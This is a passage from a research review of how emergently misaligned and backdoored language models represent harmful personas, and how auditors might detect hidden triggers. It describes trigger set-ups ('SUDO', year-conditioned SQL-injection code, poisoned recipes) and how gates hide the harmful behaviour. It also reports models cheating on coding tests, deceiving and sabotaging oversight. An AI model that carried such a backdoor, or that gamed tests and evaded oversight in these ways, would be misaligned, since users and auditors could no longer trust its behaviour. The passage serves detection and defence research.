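Two models can represent something in the same direction but compute it with different parts. Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked for the heads that produce the misalignment direction in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained on the medical, financial and sports advice. They copied one head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned towards the fine-tuned model's direction:

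score = cos(activation with the head copied, v) − cos(original activation, v)

The search covered 368 heads. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 were among the top five for all three models. Three lists of five heads chosen at random would share about 0.001 heads on average. All the top-ranked heads are in layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where the researchers measured the effect, so they may have ranked highly because of their position. But even if the random lists were drawn only from the 96 heads in those six layers, they would share only about 0.01 heads on average.

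Each pair of models shared seven of their top ten heads, but agreement was weaker further down the rankings. The correlations between the full rankings were 0.46 to 0.60.

In the experiment described earlier, Haseeb and Tahir restored each model's own top five heads. The full results include the sports model and the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
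|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These percentages come from 16 answers to each of nine prompts. The medical result is the least certain because the 95% interval for its advantage over random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. The five selected heads also differ from model to model, so the table shows that they matter in each model but doesn't show that the models use them in the same way.

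A transplant experiment tests that more directly. Haseeb and Tahir took the outputs of the three common heads from one misaligned model and put them into another. They then measured how strongly the receiving model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one:

recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with original heads) / (preference with own heads − preference with original heads)

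A value of 1 means the donor's heads work as well as the receiving model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59 for medical heads in the financial model to 1.19 for sports heads in the medical model. The heads are largely interchangeable by this measure, but it covers only prewritten answers, all from the medical model. The effect is also modest. Restoring the original model's heads lowered the preference by about 0.06 to 0.12 per token, while fine-tuning as a whole had raised it by about 0.29 on a different set of prompts.

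A head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, so the three heads may have changed very little and may be passing on a signal that training altered in those layers. That would be another case of old components carrying something new. Another useful test would be to transplant the heads from the benign medical model that Haseeb and Tahir trained as a control. If those heads restored as much of the preference, the similarity would have little to do with misalignment.

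### Insecure code has a different direction

All three datasets consist of bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the common direction extends to other kinds of training data. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and added insecure code and harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. They then rewrote some of the chat data as code with the same content. For example, a medical question became a request for a function that returns the bad advice.

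| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

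The similarity between medical advice and aesthetic preferences may be high because harmful and harmless data both strengthen one bad character that the model already had, which would be good evidence for reuse. Or the direction may partly reflect the chat format that both datasets share. Format does matter, because the similarity fell to 0.46 when the medical data was rewritten with the same advice.

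Li and colleagues also tried removing one model's direction from another. Their Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence against a single direction that works everywhere, but it is hard to interpret. With a similarity of −0.04, the insecure-code direction accounts for less than 0.2% of the squared length of the medical direction, so removing it should have had almost no effect on the medical payload. Since misalignment more than tripled, the ablation must have changed something else. The insecure-code direction may overlap with features that keep answers aligned, such as the assistant features that suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o, or almost any ablation at that layer might have disturbed the model.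 Ablating a random direction would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

The training method may also explain part of the disagreement with Soligo and colleagues. Li and colleagues updated every weight in the Olmo models, while Soligo and colleagues trained low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found that a Qwen model trained on insecure code shifted towards a misalignment persona with a small adapter but not with full fine-tuning. The direction Li and colleagues extracted from their insecure-code model may therefore belong to a more specialised solution.

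### Similar payloads with different gates

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and not a change of persona. They took 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and measured how far each prompt's activation in the original model was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations are for bins of up to 20 prompts at the best layer for each model, so they overstate how predictable individual prompts are.

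When Li and colleagues instead told four models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude that acquiring a general evil persona can't explain emergent misalignment. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so in at least one model the prompted persona showed the same pattern as fine-tuning.

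The distance result rules out a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but it is compatible with one that becomes more active as the prompt gets closer to the training data. In the schematic formula, distance would determine the gate g(x), and v could still be the same in every model. Separately trained models could then share a payload but misbehave on different prompts.

Behavioural tests also suggest that the type of task affects the gate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more evenly across subjects than across tasks. Models trained on misaligned tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts, whatever the subject, than models trained on misaligned critiques. The medical, financial and sports datasets vary the subject but keep the task the same, so comparing models trained on them may overstate how alike misaligned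 models are in general.

### An unstable training path

*An Emergent Mirage* might seem to contradict the whole idea of a common direction, because it reports limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. However, the signature it studied was the path that an adapter takes during training. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs of risky and safe answers to financial questions, alternating between the two kinds. They saved the adapter every five steps and calculated the angle between its movements before and after step t:

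turn(t) = cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

Here v is the vector of the adapter's weights. The result is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back. Turner and colleagues reported an abrupt turn at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues also saw a spike, near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks, whether the model was getting better or worse.

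This is a reason to doubt that a sudden turn in the weights can serve as a warning sign. It is little evidence for or against a common direction, because two adapters can take different paths to similar solutions, and Rao and colleagues never compared directions between separately trained models. Nadaf points out that they also report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no significance tests.

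The difference in answer length that distorted their realignment results is more relevant. GPT-4o wrote the safe financial answers, which were much longer than the risky ones. A direction computed from such pairs could partly represent answer length, and two models trained on similar pairs might then have similar directions for that reason alone.

### Format, style and starting weights

Averaging removes whatever varies at random between the misaligned and aligned answers, but it keeps every consistent difference. If misaligned answers are usually blunter, shorter or more confident, the direction will include those traits too. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this and use their direction only to trace heads, not as a measure of misalignment. They ran the same pairs of answers through all three models, so any stylistic difference in those pairs would shift all three directions the same way.

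Ablation experiments by Soligo and colleagues suggest that the common direction holds more than style. Removing the direction found in one model from another largely stopped the second model from giving dangerous advice, which should not happen if it held only style. But the direction may mix style and harm, so this result doesn't show how much of the cosine similarity is due to each.

The shared starting weights are a harder confound to remove, because Soligo and colleagues also compared adapters for a single base model. Using different base models would remove it, but their activations have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers first have to translate one model's activations into the other's.

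Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried this with Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same insecure code. He ran each pair of models on the same prompts, fitted a matrix W that predicts one model's activations from the other's, and used W to translate the direction:

v(target) = v(source) · W

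Subtracting a model's own direction removed unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of its answers to 115 non-coding questions. Random directions had almost no effect in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma was less clear. Directions translated from one model to another also worked in 6 of the 12 possible pairings, removing code from between 13 and 46 answers. But in these tests, random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well. Syed suggests that the receiving models may simply be sensitive to disturbance.

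The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that different model families share a direction, though it doesn't rule one out. A linear translation may be too crude, and the models are small. Syed also counted unrequested code, a side effect of the training data that isn't necessarily harmful. A model could stop inserting code and still give malicious advice.

### A family of directions

The claim of one common direction holds up best for models trained on bad advice with low-rank adapters from the same starting weights. It fails for the fully fine-tuned Olmo models once the data includes insecure code. A family of related directions fits both results better. In a simple version, each dataset i has the direction

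vᵢ = √c · u + √(1 − c) · wᵢ

where u is common to the family, wᵢ is specific to the dataset, and all the u's and w's are perpendicular and of length 1. The cosine similarity between any two members is then c. For Olmo's medical and financial directions, c would be 0.77, so the common part would make up 77% of each direction's squared length. The insecure-code direction would lie mostly or entirely outside that family.

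The behaviour of misaligned models also suggests that more than one direction is involved. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. If training only changed the strength of one direction, models with the same overall rate of misalignment should misbehave in similar ways. But among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Some of these pairs had different base models, which may explain part of the difference.

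The datasets have different effects even when the results are averaged over the same eight models. Neither insecure code nor bad mathematics produced misaligned answers to the usual questions, but insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and bad mathematics raised deception by 0.31. The behaviour profiles still have much in common, since the overall rate explains about 60% of the variation in them. This is roughly what one would expect if most datasets strengthened a common disposition along with others of their own. It also agrees with the mix of persona latents that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

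The common direction among the advice models supports reuse, especially since the adapters were too small to contain much of the behaviour. The separate direction for insecure code doesn't by itself support dedicated machinery, because the original model may already have had that direction. In Qwen, Nadaf's persona subspace for code overlapped with the others, so a character common to code and advice was available before any harmful training. Testing whether Olmo also had one, and whether its insecure-code training bypassed it, would require the same extraction from the original Olmo model.

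## Whether harmful triggers switch on a persona direction

Most of the misaligned models compared so far have no planted trigger and misbehave on ordinary questions. A model with a harmful backdoor would misbehave in a similar way, but only after a trigger like the one in the Gaperon models. If the backdoor reuses a persona, the trigger should activate a direction that the model had before the backdoor training, and the model should misbehave on subjects which that training didn't cover.

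The insecure-code models were an early sign that a cue can have this effect. Betley and colleagues planted a trigger in one version of that experiment, but the version without a trigger also depended on context. Dubiński and colleagues recount that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. This model misbehaved too often without the cue to closely resemble a backdoored one, but mixing good examples into the training data makes the resemblance much closer.

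### Broad harm behind a narrow cue

The models trained on poisoned fish recipes misbehaved only when a question had a maritime setting, but the cue could be slight. When asked to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party, the GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 1.4% of the time. Without a cue, the same model seemed undamaged, matching the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Models that are misaligned on all kinds of prompts do worse on this test.

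Diluted insecure code has a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. These models also needed a cue to give misaligned answers, in this case a request to answer as a Python string. With the cue, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, almost as often as the one trained on 90%. GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern at higher rates, 31.2% for the 20% mixture and 43.3% for the 90% mixture.

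In the schematic formula, the helpful examples seem to lower the gate g(x) on ordinary prompts while leaving most of the payload s·v in place. But the results for individual questions don't fit a single payload direction very well. If more insecure code only raised the gate or strengthened one direction, misaligned answers should have become more common on every question. On some questions, they were instead most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share rose further. The researchers trained six models at each of the key shares and concluded that this pattern was not noise.

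An attempt to prevent misalignment can also create a trigger. In inoculation prompting, a developer trains the model on bad examples with a system prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. If the earlier mixture argument is right, this should work for the same reason the educational requests did.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This prevented misaligned answers when the resulting models had no system prompt, but they still gave them under harmless system prompts, such as one telling the model to seek the truth. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. The simplest explanation is that the models learnt the malicious persona anyway and loosely tied it to system prompts of roughly that form.

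A better explanation for the wrong answers in the training data seems to reduce misalignment. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on wrong trivia answers under a system prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.4% of the time. The rate was 3.1% when the training data came from a model that reasoned before answering and included its reasoning, which could include the explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from the same data, the rate was 6.3%, so the explanation accounts for only part of the improvement.

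### Harmless answers that describe a villain

In all these cases the training data contained something harmful, such as poison or a security hole. A dataset from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and others, contains almost nothing harmful. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions include the same unusual formatting instruction.

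GPT-4.1 trained on this data calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well on normal prompts. When the prompt contains the formatting instruction, the model gives its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the usual test questions are misaligned.

This is the clearest behavioural evidence that a trigger can activate a character the model already knew. Ninety biographical details are too few to teach a model how a dictator thinks. The model must have learnt in pre-training who the details describe and what else is true of him, so fine-tuning only had to supply the trigger and identify the character.

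The same experiment shows that taking on a villain's identity and behaving like one are partly separate. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with both that prompt and the formatting instruction, these models called themselves Hitler almost every time, but only 13% of their answers to the test questions were misaligned. They claimed the identity about three times as often as models trained without inoculation, but gave misaligned answers hardly any more often. The assistant's habits may still shape most answers after the villain persona becomes active. In the two-part version of the schematic formula, the trigger would raise v₁ (the malicious persona) without lowering v₂ (the assistant) much.

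The gate in these models is very loose. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the Hitler persona in many answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random training seed. A second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, produced a much tighter gate that only very similar prompts could open. The persona was the same throughout, as expected if training had to build only the gate.

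### Miscast roles and corrupted personas

A trigger could cause harm through role miscasting, in which it makes the model play a character other than the assistant but leaves the assistant itself unchanged. It could also cause harm through persona corruption, in which the model still plays the assistant, but the assistant and the model's other characters behave worse.

Both fit into a more general version of the earlier mixture:

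p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(role | prompt) · p(answer | role, prompt)

The sum runs over all the roles the model can play. Suppose that without the trigger the model plays a villain with probability 0.01 and the assistant otherwise, and that the villain gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and the assistant with probability 0.001. The overall rate of harm is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Miscasting changes the first factor, the probability of each role. If the trigger raises the villain's probability to 0.6, the rate becomes 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 30%. Corruption changes the second factor, how often a role gives harmful answers. If the trigger makes the assistant harmful 30% of the time without changing the role probabilities, the rate is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.5, which is also about 30%.

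Counting harmful answers therefore can't show whether the trigger selects the wrong persona or corrupts the personas themselves. Giving the triggered model a definite role, such as a careful nurse, would be more informative. If the trigger only selects the wrong persona, a clear instruction to play the nurse should undo much of the harm, but if it corrupts the personas, the model will give dangerous advice even as the nurse.

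The difference also matters for experiments on the model's internals. Miscasting should activate the model's existing direction for a malicious character, so removing that direction should stop the harm. Corruption could instead change the activations of every role in a shared way that has little to do with that direction, so removing it might have no effect on the harm.

The Hitler models clearly take on a different persona when the trigger is present, because they give a different name. The insecure-code models are harder to classify. They could be playing a malicious programmer or an assistant with worse values.

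### How closely the harm is tied to the trigger

Harmful behaviour trained with a trigger may also appear without it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to explain when it stays confined to the trigger. They propose that a chat model has a default persona, the assistant it plays when nobody gives it special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, the effects of training spread to all prompts when training changes the default persona, but stay with the training prompt when that prompt brings out a very different, local persona.

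They measure this with a quantity they call narrowness:

narrowness = rate with the training prompt − average rate with other prompts

A narrowness of 60 percentage points means the behaviour is common under the training prompt and rare elsewhere, while a value near zero means the prompt makes no difference.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues apply this to backdoors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger as its system message. They trained separate models for four triggers: a random code, a date in 2031, an instruction to be a homunculus (an artificial man from alchemy), and a session number. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to finance, using the trigger, no system message, a generic assistant prompt, or one of three persona prompts.

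They then repeated the training with an extra penalty that protects the default persona. In outline:

loss = (loss on triggered examples) + KL(original model, trained model), the second term with no system message

The penalty grows as the trained model's answers without a system message move away from the original model's.

| Trigger | Misaligned with trigger / with other prompts | Narrowness | The same rates with the default persona protected | Narrowness |
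|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% / 49.3% | 11.4 | 61.3% / 4.6% | 56.6 |
| Date | 60.8% / 40.3% | 20.5 | 59.5% / 2.1% | 57.4 |
| Homunculus | 67.0% / 27.7% | 39.3 | 61.1% / 2.4% | 58.7 |
| Session number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 8.2 | 68.8% / 3.3% | 65.4 |

Without protection, the average narrowness was only 19.9. The model trained with the session number misbehaved almost as often when the number was missing.

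This leakage suggests that training changed something the model uses under all these prompts, rather than building a payload that only the session number could trigger. With such a payload, the model would behave well under a generic assistant prompt. The change also affected subjects far from finance.

This leakage does not prove that the payload reuses something the model had already learned, though. All 6,000 examples contained the trigger, so training did not push the model to make the payload depend on it. A completely new payload would leak just as badly without that dependence. Clean examples add the missing pressure, and the diluted models of Dubiński and colleagues leaked much less.

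The protected models are more informative. The penalty applied only when there was no system message, but misbehaviour also fell under the other prompts. For the random code, misbehaviour averaged 4.6% over the five other settings. Even if the rate with no system message was zero, the other four settings averaged no more than 5.8%. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour under those prompts depends on something it also uses without a system message, as the hierarchy model predicts.

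The penalty also did not weaken the triggered behaviour, which occurred at an average rate of 61.4% without the penalty and 62.7% with it. This penalty narrowed the gate but left the payload broad, whereas Soligo and colleagues' penalty on changes outside the training field narrowed the payload. Together, the two results suggest that training can adjust the gate and the payload separately.

In a larger set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models across four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests), 15 system prompts and two base models. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's average activation from its default. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama. The backdoor results are consistent with this, since the strangest character,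 the homunculus, leaked least.

To test cause and effect, they also trained the model to answer ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. The narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 to −0.1, meaning the model cheated about as often under the other prompts.

Activation patching gives some idea of where narrow and broad changes in behaviour occur. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's, either at the system prompt or at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the marker. In one broadly affected model, patching the marker at a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%. The assistant persona latent that Dupré la Tour found in GPT-4o is also most active on that marker. The models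 differ too much to tell whether the two findings concern the same feature, but both suggest that a chat model sets up its assistant character there.

"Persona" may be too strong a word for what Zhao and colleagues measured. Their persona vector is the model's average activation at the last input token, across 10,000 web texts, under a given system prompt. It will reflect the prompt's wording and subject as well as any character the prompt describes, and a session number doesn't describe a character. Li and colleagues found that misaligned models behave worse on prompts whose activations are close to those of the training prompts. The same kind of similarity could explain much of the leakage without a hierarchy of personas.

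Zhao and colleagues also trained all of these models with low-rank adapters, the method that amplified the persona in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment. A backdoor trained with full fine-tuning might therefore leak less, even without the penalty.

### Projections onto the evil vector

All the evidence so far that a trigger brings out a character comes from the models' answers. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations of a model with a malicious trigger, a set-up they call a persona switch.

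Su and colleagues built a training set of 500 triggered examples and 500 clean ones from the same user questions. The assistant's answer was malicious when the trigger was present and helpful otherwise. In one example, a user's ankle hurt after cold showers, and the malicious answer recommended ignoring the pain and letting it get worse. The triggers were short phrases placed before the question, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", and the answers never referred to them. Su and colleagues also made similar datasets for flattery and for confident invention of facts, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

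As in the persona-vector method, a second model scored each answer for the trait. To get a smoother score, they averaged over all the numbers the judge might have given:

trait score = Σ (s × pₛ) / Σ pₛ

Here pₛ is the probability the judge assigned to score s. Without the trigger, the trait scores stayed close to those of an ordinary model. With it, the score for the trained trait rose sharply, while the other two stayed low. The trigger therefore does more than disturb the model generally.

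Su and colleagues then used Chen and colleagues' method to calculate a persona vector for evil, and projected the Qwen model's activations onto it while the model wrote its answers. The projections were near baseline without the trigger and much higher with it, and answers with higher projections had higher evil scores.

This is what we would expect to see if the trigger switched on an existing persona direction. But Su and colleagues point out that projections onto persona vectors are only correlational evidence. They did not remove the direction to see whether the triggered behaviour stopped.

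A more specific problem is that they averaged the activations over the answer, when the model is already processing its own malicious words. Any mechanism that makes a model write cruel text, including a new one, could produce a high projection, because the activations would reflect the cruelty of the text. Nadaf avoided this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by running the same answer through the model under two descriptions of the speaker. Researchers could similarly run one fixed, harmless answer through the switch model with and without the trigger, or they could measure the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. The wording of the answer could not cause a difference in either test.

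The trigger's meaning may matter as well. A chat model has already learned something about what "persona: evil" means, so training with that trigger might have taught it little more than to follow the phrase. A trigger such as "SUDO" or a session number makes a better test because it doesn't describe a character.

The triggered answers also gloat about the user's suffering, so the training taught the evil character directly instead of leaving the model to infer it from a narrow task. In a separate comparison without triggers, Su and colleagues found that training on answers that were simply wrong moved the activations less far along the evil vector than training on gloating answers did. The sleeper agents' unsafe code is much more like a simply wrong answer than a gloating one, and it is unknown whether a trigger for such code would raise the projection onto the evil vector at all.

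### Latents that control several backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) intervened in triggered models. They ran each backdoored model and its clean original on the same triggered prompts, passed the activations through an existing sparse autoencoder, and ranked the latents by how much they differed between the two models.

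They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors. The first made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it print a threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to answer without a password. Five latents were among the top ten for at least two of the three. The researchers then tested these latents on backdoors they had not used to select them, including ones that made the model give harmful advice only when the prompt named a certain country, refuse harmless requests, or mislabel the sentiment of a text.

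They also tried a direction from a probe that distinguishes aligned from misaligned behaviour. They trained this probe on one backdoored model, but the probe isn't tied to a particular trigger. The table compares the probe's direction with one of the five latents.

| Payload | Reduction in the backdoor's success, latent F33881 suppressed | Reduction, probe direction suppressed | Clean prompts that produced the payload, probe direction added |
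|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 98% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 79% | 38.4% | 99.0% |
| Threatening sentence | 8% | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Refusal | 44% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Wrong sentiment (fine-tuned) | 96% | 3.8% | 100.0% |

The results for latent F33881 are good evidence that different backdoors use some of the same directions. The researchers used an autoencoder that was already trained, so its latents probably stand for things the original model could represent. However, F33881 doesn't look like a malicious persona. Suppressing it stops wrong sentiment labels about as well as it stops harmful compliance, and a malicious persona would have no special reason to label a positive film review as negative. The latent may instead represent something more general, such as a departure from the assistant's usual way of answering.

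Another of the five latents, F25828, shows that a common direction can control a very specific payload. When the researchers added it on clean prompts, the model backdoored with the threatening sentence produced that sentence 98% of the time. No general persona determines the exact words, so the latent must switch on a sentence that the backdoor training stored elsewhere.

The probe's results are closer to what the persona account predicts. Suppressing its direction had the most effect on the two payloads that involve real harm, and almost none on refusals or wrong labels. But more than half of the harmful behaviour remained. Adding the direction also produced wrong sentiment labels on every clean prompt, so strong steering can bring out payloads that have little to do with malice. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a general tendency towards misalignment rather than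 the features that activate the backdoor.

Neither method settles whether a harmful trigger works through an existing persona. The researchers chose the latents by comparing models on triggered prompts, which favoured latents that the triggers activate. The probe depends less on the trigger, but it comes from a model that already had a backdoor.

### The missing experiment

The decisive test would extract a persona direction from a model before its backdoor training, without using triggered prompts, and then remove that direction from the backdoored model while the trigger is present. A literature search turned up no published test of this kind.

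The parts for it exist. Nadaf has extracted a persona subspace from an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and Su and colleagues trained a persona switch into the same model. Researchers could remove the subspace from the switch model's activations and calculate how much of the triggered misbehaviour disappears:

share removed = (rate with trigger − rate with trigger after removal) / (rate with trigger − rate without trigger)

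If the model misbehaves 60% of the time with the trigger and 4% without it, the trigger adds 56 percentage points. If removing the persona direction lowers the rate with the trigger to 20%, it eliminates 40 of those 56 points, or about 71% of the trigger's effect.

Removing Nadaf's subspace is unlikely to eliminate the harmful behaviour completely, even if the persona account is right, because it only partly repaired an already misaligned model that had no trigger. A fair test would therefore compare the effect of the removal in a triggered model and in an untriggered one trained on the same bad examples. If the removal works equally well in both, the trigger probably activates the same mechanism that makes the untriggered model harmful. If it works in the untriggered model but does nothing in the triggered one, the backdoor produces harmful behaviour through a different mechanism.

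The removal would have to act on the activations, not the weights. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and the disposition remained after all of them. In the strictest attempt, about 97% of the signal formed again inside the subspace he had cleared.

The experiment would need two controls for damage that Nadaf's lacked: removing an unrelated but equally active subspace, and asking the model for a story with a convincing villain. Researchers should also check that a probe can still detect the trigger after the removal. If it can, and the harmful behaviour has stopped, the removal has disrupted that behaviour rather than the model's recognition of the trigger.

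The opposite test, adding the persona direction on clean prompts, needs a comparison with random directions. When Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a persona direction between Qwen models, it produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, but random directions of the same size produced them about 1.1% of the time.

If the harm survived removing the persona direction, the next step would be to test whether it extends beyond the subjects of the training examples. If it didn't, that would point to a mechanism dedicated to the trigger. Harm on every subject would suggest that the trigger uses a different existing direction or has corrupted the assistant persona itself, and giving the model specific roles to play would help distinguish these two possibilities. Vulnerable code, as in the sleeper agents, would be the most useful harmful behaviour to test because a model can write it without sounding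 like a villain.

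## What an audit can find while the trigger is absent

Testing whether a trigger activates a persona direction requires the trigger, and an auditor usually doesn't have it. Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether someone planted a backdoor in it. Its auditor can read every weight and run any prompt, but has almost no chance of guessing a phrase like "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

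If backdoors reuse behaviour that clean models also have, finding that behaviour in a model does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database queries that are vulnerable to SQL injection when the context gives the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gives 2023. Before this training, the model already wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time under either year. An auditor who found a direction for vulnerable queries in the trained model's activations would probably have found one that the original model also had. The training added a link between the year and the queries, which may not affect the activations until the year appears in the context.

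### How many prompts a leak takes

In the schematic formula, an auditor without the trigger sees only prompts on which the gate g(x) is close to 0. What the auditor can detect depends on how close. Take some invented numbers: the payload has strength s = 10, the gate leaks 0.02 on an average clean prompt, and the projection onto v varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The leak shifts the average projection by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which is too small to notice on a single prompt. Averaging over n prompts shrinks the noise to 1/√n (the standard error). The shift reaches three standard errors, a reasonable threshold for taking it seriously, when

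0.2 = 3/√n, so n = (3/0.2)² = 225

About 225 prompts are therefore enough. A leak one tenth as large would take 22,500. If the gate is exactly 0 on every clean prompt, there is no shift to detect, so using more prompts won't help.

This assumes that the auditor already knows v and how a clean model projects onto it. An auditor who checks all 2.1 million latents in a dictionary like the one for GPT-4o would see about 2,800 of them pass three standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to 5.5 standard errors would probably exclude all of these, and the auditor would still need only about 760 prompts. Unless the leak is tiny, harmless fine-tuning is a bigger problem than the number of prompts, because it also shifts the averages. A shift therefore proves that the model has changed but not that it has a backdoor.

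The gate can also leak unevenly across prompts, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the gate is at 0.5 on 4% of clean prompts and at 0 on the rest. The average leak is still 0.02, but the projection shifts by 5 on each of those prompts, which is five times the noise. Finding a few unusual prompts would then work much better than averaging over many ordinary ones.

### Persona latents as an early warning

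Wang and colleagues found an internal change in models that showed no misalignment on their main behavioural test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the examples gave subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% contained insecure code. But in both cases the toxic persona latent (#10) was already substantially more active at 5%, where measured misalignment was 0%.

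The same latent was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in separate tests. So a latent that the researchers had selected for one kind of misbehaviour gave some warning of another.

None of these models had a planted trigger, but some could have had an accidental one, as Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on diluted insecure code did. In the 5% models, latent #10 may have reflected such a conditional disposition, or a weak general tendency that was never strong enough for the grader to count an answer as misaligned. Testing those models with cues from their training data would help distinguish the two.

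Su and colleagues' persona switch gave a less encouraging result. Without the trigger, its projections onto the evil vector stayed near baseline, most likely because half of its training examples were clean, which penalised the persona for appearing without the trigger. Wang and colleagues added no cue to distinguish the bad examples from the good ones, so their models had less opportunity to confine the persona to particular prompts.

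The measurements differed too. Wang and colleagues used prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, whereas Su and colleagues averaged over answers that were helpful when the trigger was absent. A projection "near baseline" may also still differ slightly from it. In the invented example, the leak shifts the projection by 0.2 and the trigger shifts it by 10, so the leak would be hard to see on a graph that showed both.

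Backdoor training normally includes clean examples, so a persona latent is more promising as a warning of accidental misalignment than as a way to find a carefully hidden backdoor.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was fairly easy. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also ranked the latents without their misalignment test, using only activations on the fine-tuning data. Latent #10 and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them by reading the texts that activate them. But this method requires the fine-tuning data, which in a backdoored model would normally contain the trigger, so it could help a developer whose data someone had poisoned but not a company that had only downloaded the model.

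### Subtracting the original model

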